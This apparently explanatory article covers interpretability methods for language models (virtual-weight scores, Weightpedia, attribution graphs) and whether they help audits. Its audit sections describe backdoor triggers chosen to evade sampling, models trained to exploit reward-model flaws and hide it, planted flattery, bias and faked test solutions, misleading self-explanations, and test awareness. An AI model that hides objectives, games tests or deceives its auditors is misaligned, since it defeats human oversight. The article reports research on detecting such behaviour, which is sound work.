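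*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is set to zero. The loss at each position is −ln(probability of the correct token), measured in *nats*. Suppose again that a weight adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 if that token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 if another token is correct. The weight is therefore helpful overall only if its token is correct more than about 21% of the time. Effectiveness is 0.105 either way, so it can't distinguish a helpful weight from a harmful one.

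By this test, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, since its token is never correct.

Effectiveness takes little enough computation that Turner and colleagues calculated it for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that don't feed the output scores directly. A typical weight also helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish which effect is larger. They therefore measured helpfulness for selected examples and for random samples of weights.

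### What the scores reveal

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted that token's weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group, and "T" came first and "E" second. The leading continuations were all in capitals, which makes sense because "IN" tends to appear in all-caps text.

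Large weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

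Effectiveness also helped explain a feature that activates on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position has little net effect because it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention provides a signal that the surrounding text is code, on both spaces and line breaks. The negative weights cancel this signal on spaces, so the feature activates strongly only on line breaks.

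To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle were sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. The most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

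### Why filtering isn't enough

If most virtual weights do nothing useful, removing them might leave a network small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The unpruned model's loss was 3.38.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
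| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Even after the 85% cut, the expanded model had about 17 times as many weights as the original. Removing 99% of its weights brought it down to roughly the original's size but made its predictions much worse.

The results for helpfulness are similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of the effects were tiny, so some of those weights may have looked helpful by chance. But tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model still have a statistically clear benefit.

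A viewer may not need all of the virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of them provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it may understate the damage from removing many together.

Turner and colleagues doubt that any other score would do much better, because they think the problem is the choice of units. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, and all of them may be helpful. An extra unit that means "a word has just ended" would reduce this to 2,000 weights, with 1,000 into the unit and 1,000 out of it. Filtering can't find this shorter description, because none of the million weights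 is useless. Parameter decomposition is one way to look for better units, but Turner and colleagues expect interference between its pieces too.

Some of the interference could reflect incomplete training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. But more training probably wouldn't remove it, because in the toy networks it became more regular with longer training but didn't disappear.

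### Scores for larger models

The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, so testing each connection separately is impractical. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cheaper score based on which features are active together:

score = virtual weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

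The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted towards tokens where the target is strongly active. A connection with a virtual weight of 5 scores 0 if its two features are never active together, while one with a virtual weight of 0.5 scores 2 if the fraction is 4.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this score on a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Sorting by the score instead removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

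The score can make a tiny weight look important if the two features it connects are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the score depends on the choice of dataset, so it no longer describes the weights alone.

The score also misses connections that work by keeping a feature off. If a source always prevents its target from activating, the two are never active together, so the connection scores 0, just like a useless one. When Turner and colleagues calculate effectiveness, they avoid this by working out what the target's activation would have been without the weight, so they can detect negative weights like those from spaces to the line-break feature.

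All these scores measure one weight at a time. If two weights do the same job, removing either may barely affect performance, while removing both harms it a lot. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning a ranking of all the components together. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, largely keeps the k highest-ranked components and mostly replaces the others. It then adjusts the ranking to improve the result. A component ranks highly if it is useful alongside the others in groups of many sizes.

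This method was used to find which weight changes make Llama 3.1 refuse requests. The chat version of the model is a base model whose weights were changed by further training. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their base-model values removed the refusals while preserving the model's abilities. The ranking applies only to the behaviour chosen for the test, whereas effectiveness covers everything the model does on a general dataset.

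### Describing when a weight matters

A score measures how much a weight matters on average, but not when it matters. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim built Weightpedia to find out when individual weights matter in OpenAI's weight-sparse Python model. They study the model's own weights instead of virtual ones, which is practical because nearly all of the model's weights are zero.

Lin and colleagues report that the two researchers pick a nonzero weight at random, set it to zero and measure how much the predictions change across many samples of code. They then look at samples with large, medium and small changes, and at what activates the two units that the weight connects. They aim to write a short Python function that predicts when the weight matters.

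Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this process:

1. A program runs the model with and without the weight and measures the KL divergence at every token.
2. It collects the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence and gives them to a language model.
3. The language model writes 100 candidate functions. Each looks at a token and its neighbours, up to eight tokens away, and returns true if the weight should matter there.
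4. The program scores the candidates and tests the best one on text that the language model has not seen.

The scoring uses two experiments, both compared with the rise in loss when the weight is set to zero everywhere. In the first, the program keeps the weight where the function returns true and sets it to zero elsewhere. *Recovery* is the share of the rise that this prevents. In the second, the program keeps the weight only where the function returns false, and the share prevented is the *inverse*. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and the rise is 0.00004 in the first experiment and 0.00036 in the second, recovery is 90% and the inverse is 10%.

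A description passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and the function returns true on no more than half the tokens. A function that returned true at random on half the tokens would get about 50% on both measures and fail. In the Python model, one weight that matters on the keywords `import` and `from` passed with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The researchers tested two sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse and dense story models come from Drori's work on pruning, and Pythia-70m is a small general language model. The researchers also applied a stricter test that required a weight's score to hold across different samples of unseen text.

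| Model | Passed one test on unseen text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model (sparse) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model (sparse) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model (dense) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate for sparse models as 12 to 31%. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, compared with 5 to 9% for dense models. All these percentages refer to nonzero weights.

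The two story models offer the fairest comparison because they share a design and a dataset. The sparse model did about twice as well on the ordinary test and six times as well on the stricter one, probably in part because individual weights in dense models tend to do less. Weights with very small effects were harder to describe in every model, since random variation can hide what they do.

The order of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages, because changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the success rate by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order. The method also fails on weights that have a clear role but no short Python description, such as a weight that matters only in sentences about people.

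For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score depended heavily on which descriptions were permitted. This weight helps stop the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. When functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, where the maximum is about 1, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When they could also use the eight previous tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

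These descriptions can reveal details that a unit's top-activating examples hide. One neuron in the sparse story model activates most strongly on verbs such as "said" and "whispered", so it looks like a detector for speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects and grouped them by when they matter:

| Number of weights | When they matter |
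|---|---|
| 6 | On speech verbs, where they raise the activation |
| 3 | Mainly on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", where they lower it |
| 1 | On "would" and "could", where it lowers the activation |
| 7 | On commas and full stops |
| 3 | On other specific words or patterns |

The neuron's most negative activations are on "is" and "are". The punctuation weights explain much of this, because in these stories the two words often come shortly after a comma or full stop. The table's description for "would" and "could" failed the test, with a recovery of only 27%.

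A successful description predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the rest of the computation. The unseen text came from the same kind of source as the text used to write the descriptions, so the descriptions may fail on text from other sources.

### Tracing one prompt instead

An *attribution graph* avoids averaging by showing how a model produced one particular token. Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying these graphs.

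In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, the nodes are mainly tokens from the prompt, active features and possible next tokens. The strength of an edge is

source activation × virtual weight

If the source is inactive, the edge disappears, however large its weight. The virtual weights also include routes through attention, which are linear because Ameisen and colleagues hold each head's attention fixed at its values for the prompt. The strengths of the edges into a feature then add up to its total input before the nonlinear step.

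In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features that promote the letters D, A and G. These letter features raise the score for "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

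Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold, and the pruned graph accounts for about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The user can then click through the remaining nodes, follow their connections and group similar features. Neuronpedia reports that several other groups have built versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, although some components remain hard to interpret.

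A graph shows how several steps combine on one input, which a list of scores for separate weights can't do. It can also include a connection that matters on that input but has a tiny average score because it rarely matters elsewhere. For example, a weight with an effectiveness of 0.105 on one token in a million averages about 0.0000001, while a weight with an effectiveness of 0.0002 on one token in 100 averages about 20 times as much.

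But one graph isn't enough to show that a connection is useless or harmful in general. Turner and colleagues needed the whole training set to show that the weight from "IN" to "utions" never helps. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on something having switched them off.

Holding attention fixed hides another part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a three-option question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option. Lin and colleagues describe a newer graph, for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, with extra attention nodes that show which pairs of features cause one position to attend to another.

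Ameisen and colleagues also tried a compromise between one prompt and all text. They gave models 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features for answers ending in 5. A graph for 36 + 59 would show only the first connection.

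For the 18-layer model, readers can explore the weights between all 2,931 such features in an interactive display. The display was readable partly because addition is a narrow task and the researchers could plot each feature's response to every problem. They acknowledge mislabelling many of the same features when they relied only on general text.

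## Whether these displays help people audit a model

An audit is a search for faults or hidden behaviour by someone who doesn't know what there is to find. Most research on features and circuits starts from an easier position, because the researchers choose which behaviour to study. Gao and colleagues, for example, chose the task of closing a string and then looked for the circuit that did it.

A display could help an auditor see what might be wrong with a model, check a suspicion, or find a fault that simpler methods would miss. Each kind of help needs its own evidence. For example, a display that leads the auditor to good suspicions adds nothing if the auditor could have reached the same ones by asking the model a few questions.

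### What an auditor needs

An auditor can question a model just by sending it prompts. A dataset view also needs the model's activations and a suitable collection of inputs. A weight view needs the weights, and usually activations and data too, because most labels on units come from examples.

Companies that sell access to a model normally let customers only send text and read the reply, which rules out every display of the model's internals. Publishing the weights makes such displays possible, but the training data usually stays private. An outside auditor then has to use another dataset, which can change what a unit seems to mean.

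### A trigger that almost never appears

Suppose a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, which appears on 1 token in 10 million. If a display samples n tokens at random, the chance that the phrase appears in the sample at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

| Tokens sampled | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 3.1 million (Neuronpedia's dashboard page) | 0.31 | 27% |
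| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 122 million (Neuronpedia's Gemma 3 pages) | 12.2 | Over 99.99% |

These figures assume that the appearances are independent. If the phrase appears ten times in each document that contains it, a million tokens of whole documents will include it only about 1% of the time. Someone who plants a trigger can also choose a string that no ordinary text contains, so that no sample of ordinary text will include it, however large.

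Even if the phrase is in the sample, the auditor may not notice it. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens has 122,000 activations in the largest sample above. The 12 that involve the trigger appear in a list of top examples only if they are among the strongest.

Weight views could help here because the weights are present whether or not the trigger appears. The hidden unit h₅ in the diamond network was off for every training example, but its weights and bias show exactly which inputs turn it on. Gao and colleagues similarly predicted their model's bracket-counting errors from its circuit.

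This is much harder in a large language model. A trigger may be a combination of words that several attention heads bring together, in which case it can't be read from any single unit's weights. WeightLens failed to describe many features for the same reason. The features also come from training an autoencoder on a dataset, and the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that wasn't in that dataset.

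Filtering the weights can make a model harder to audit. A weight that acts only on a trigger missing from the dataset has a measured effectiveness of zero, so it would be among the first weights removed by the pruning that Turner and colleagues tried.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test audits by training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered this objective.

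The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the unsuccessful fourth team could only send the model prompts. The successful teams' methods included searching autoencoder features, trying to provoke the behaviour, and searching the training data. The difference in results is good evidence that access helps an audit, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoder features contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights.

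Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming tests, in versions of Llama 3.3. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This gave 56 models.

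The auditor could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool, and it investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
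| Chat, and a helper that has the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that chooses the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and replies altered by pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model.

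The displays did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With autoencoder features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two helpers that only prompted the model.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped. Sheshadri and colleagues had computed the autoencoder features from 50 general prompts, which lacked the trigger, so this may be a small example of the rare-trigger problem. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this lead and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts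 on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. For a model that faked solutions to programming tests, the autoencoder tool showed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Presentation also mattered for the prompting tools, which did no better than chat alone when the auditor had to write its own inputs instead of relying on a helper. Presenting the features better might therefore raise the autoencoder tool's score too, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered out incoherent features.

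### When the model's explanation is wrong

Questioning a model works well if its answers reveal what it is doing, but the main reason for looking inside is that they might not. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether models revealed this. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten named fields in each input. In one scenario, a model might decide whether to violate a safety policy based on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk.

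A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions honestly, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation. A language model then received ten inputs with a trained model's answers, plus one kind of extra evidence, and tried to predict that model's answers to 90 more inputs.

| Extra evidence | Honest models | Models trained without explanations | Misleading models |
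|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Slopes, refined by a method called RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graphs | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when the model was honest and slightly harmful when it wasn't. The slopes, which measure how strongly the answer responds to each field, helped in every case. Features and attribution graphs did not reliably help, although auditors would most want them when a model is misleading.

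Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measures. They gave each field an importance score. After accounting for which field it was and its value, whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for RelP and about 2% or less for autoencoder features. A feature's activation shows that information is present, so a feature for colour can be active because the prompt mentions a colour, even if colour doesn't affect the model's answer. RelP uses the slope, which shows whether changing the information would change the answer.

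The test may somewhat understate how useful features are. The autoencoders and transcoders came from a public collection made before anyone planted these rules, so they may have had no features suitable for detecting them. The models were also small, and the language model was given ten random inputs and could not choose what to test. But the rules were simple and the relevant fields had names, so most real audits would be harder.

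### Behaviour that nobody planted

Testing displays on planted behaviour can make them look more useful than they are. Anthropic researchers report in *Activation Oracles* that a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations could extract a secret word from a model trained never to say it. In that kind of test, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt, so the concept behind it doesn't stand out.

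Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such mistakes in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, a programmer's function called `randomNum` took two inputs named `max` and `min`, but added them in a way that let the result exceed `max`. Google's Gemma 3 described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

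They used thousands of these experiments to test three tools. A language model read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It could also consult autoencoder features, an activation oracle, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied.

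The result held when they varied how much information the tools provided. They measured performance as the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On Gemma 3, the tools changed this chance by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every change was consistent with zero. The tools affected individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it.

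The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case an auditor would need weights or circuits, or that current tools may fail to extract that information. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

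The study also leaves out some situations in which displays might be more useful. The researchers excluded behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses to a prompt, and they didn't let the predictor change activations because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. A real auditor can run the experiment, and a full investigation cost only about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. When changing the prompt can settle a question, the result is better evidence than a description of the activations.

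### Suggesting an explanation

Defenders of these tools often answer that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

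They described each behaviour to two older language models without mentioning the cause. For every case, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and it was often the first guess. Four cases can't settle the question, and a description by someone who knows the cause may contain hints. But the cases do show that a tool can find a correct explanation that could have been found without it.

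The argument for suggestions is stronger when an auditor has no strange behaviour to describe. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural language autoencoders* on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that audits using the tool succeeded four to five times as often as the baselines, but still only 12 to 15% of the time.

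Companies also use such tools to assess models before release, when nobody knows which problems a model has. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other problems. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic's later assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Anthropic qualified most of these examples with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

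Dubach reports that natural-language autoencoders indicated such suspicion in 26% of transcripts from a programming test, while Anthropic found it in under 1% of ordinary conversations. A difference in that direction is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many individual readings were right. The wording of the descriptions deserves particular caution. Dubach points out that they sound like an inner monologue partly because the first stage of training used text from a language model asked to imagine a model's thoughts.

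### Checking it

An auditor can check a suspicion by changing the suspected unit and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) did this with three planted objectives in each of two models. The method compares a model with a panel of reference models and looks for features in the part of the model's activations that the shared features can't account for. Suppressing the features found this way reduced the measured expression of the objectives from 100% to zero.

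This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label. As with other ablations, though, suppression can make answers generic, and a generic answer may lack the planted objective along with much else. The researchers therefore use the method to diagnose the model, not to repair it. The test may also have been easier than a real audit, because none of the reference models shared the hidden objectives. If every model in the panel had learned the same fault from similar data, the comparison could miss it.

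### What people do with the charts

Language models did the auditing in all the 2026 benchmarks above. The most detailed evidence about people comes from an older study of simpler displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use charts of how each input affected a model's predictions. The models, which weren't neural networks, used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted several problems in the data.

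For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the chart for age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
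| A few misclassified examples were not enough to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns containing the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Several names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The task was easier than an audit because each problem had a question directing participants to the relevant part of the data or model, and any expression of confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as noticing the problem.

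Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. For each of the three kinds of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on its axis meant.

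People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who saw one curve for each input did better than people who saw scores dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Every participant had charts, so the study doesn't show that having charts is worse than having none.

Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that let users ask follow-up questions and that encourage slower reasoning. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, provides some support for interaction. Professional data scientists explored a model through linked charts and asked to use the tool in their own work. This suggests they found it useful, but it doesn't show that the tool helps people find faults. Similarly, NeuroViz's users liked it but weren't tested on what they had learned.

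### How builders test their tools

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviews 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning, each presenting an interactive tool meant to help people understand or improve models. Every paper included a case study of someone drawing conclusions from the display, and about two-thirds collected users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed.

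Most of the 52 papers reviewed described something a user did or could do after learning from the tool, such as correcting labels or removing a layer. But someone made a change in only 27 of them, and that person was an expert user rather than one of the tool's creators in only 15. Only 19 papers reported how a change affected the model or its training. The review included Facebook's ActiVis.

Another weakness was that many papers used famous datasets, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, whose patterns researchers already knew. In some, the same few experts gave advice during both the design and the evaluation of a tool. Such a case study can show that a tool helped somebody once. To show that it usually helps, researchers would have to compare how people do with and without it across many cases.

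The 52 papers were chosen partly because they claimed that human knowledge could improve a model, so the proportions may not apply to every visualisation tool. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that case studies are reasonable for exploring new designs, but object to drawing general conclusions from them. They ask builders to report a model's performance before and after any change, how long users took to learn the tool, where users became confused or failed, and how much searching it took to find the examples in the paper.

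Automated auditors make the missing comparison much easier because researchers can run the same audit hundreds of times with and without a tool. But people may make different mistakes from automated auditors. The auditor in AuditBench often underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did so. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues more often trusted their charts too readily.
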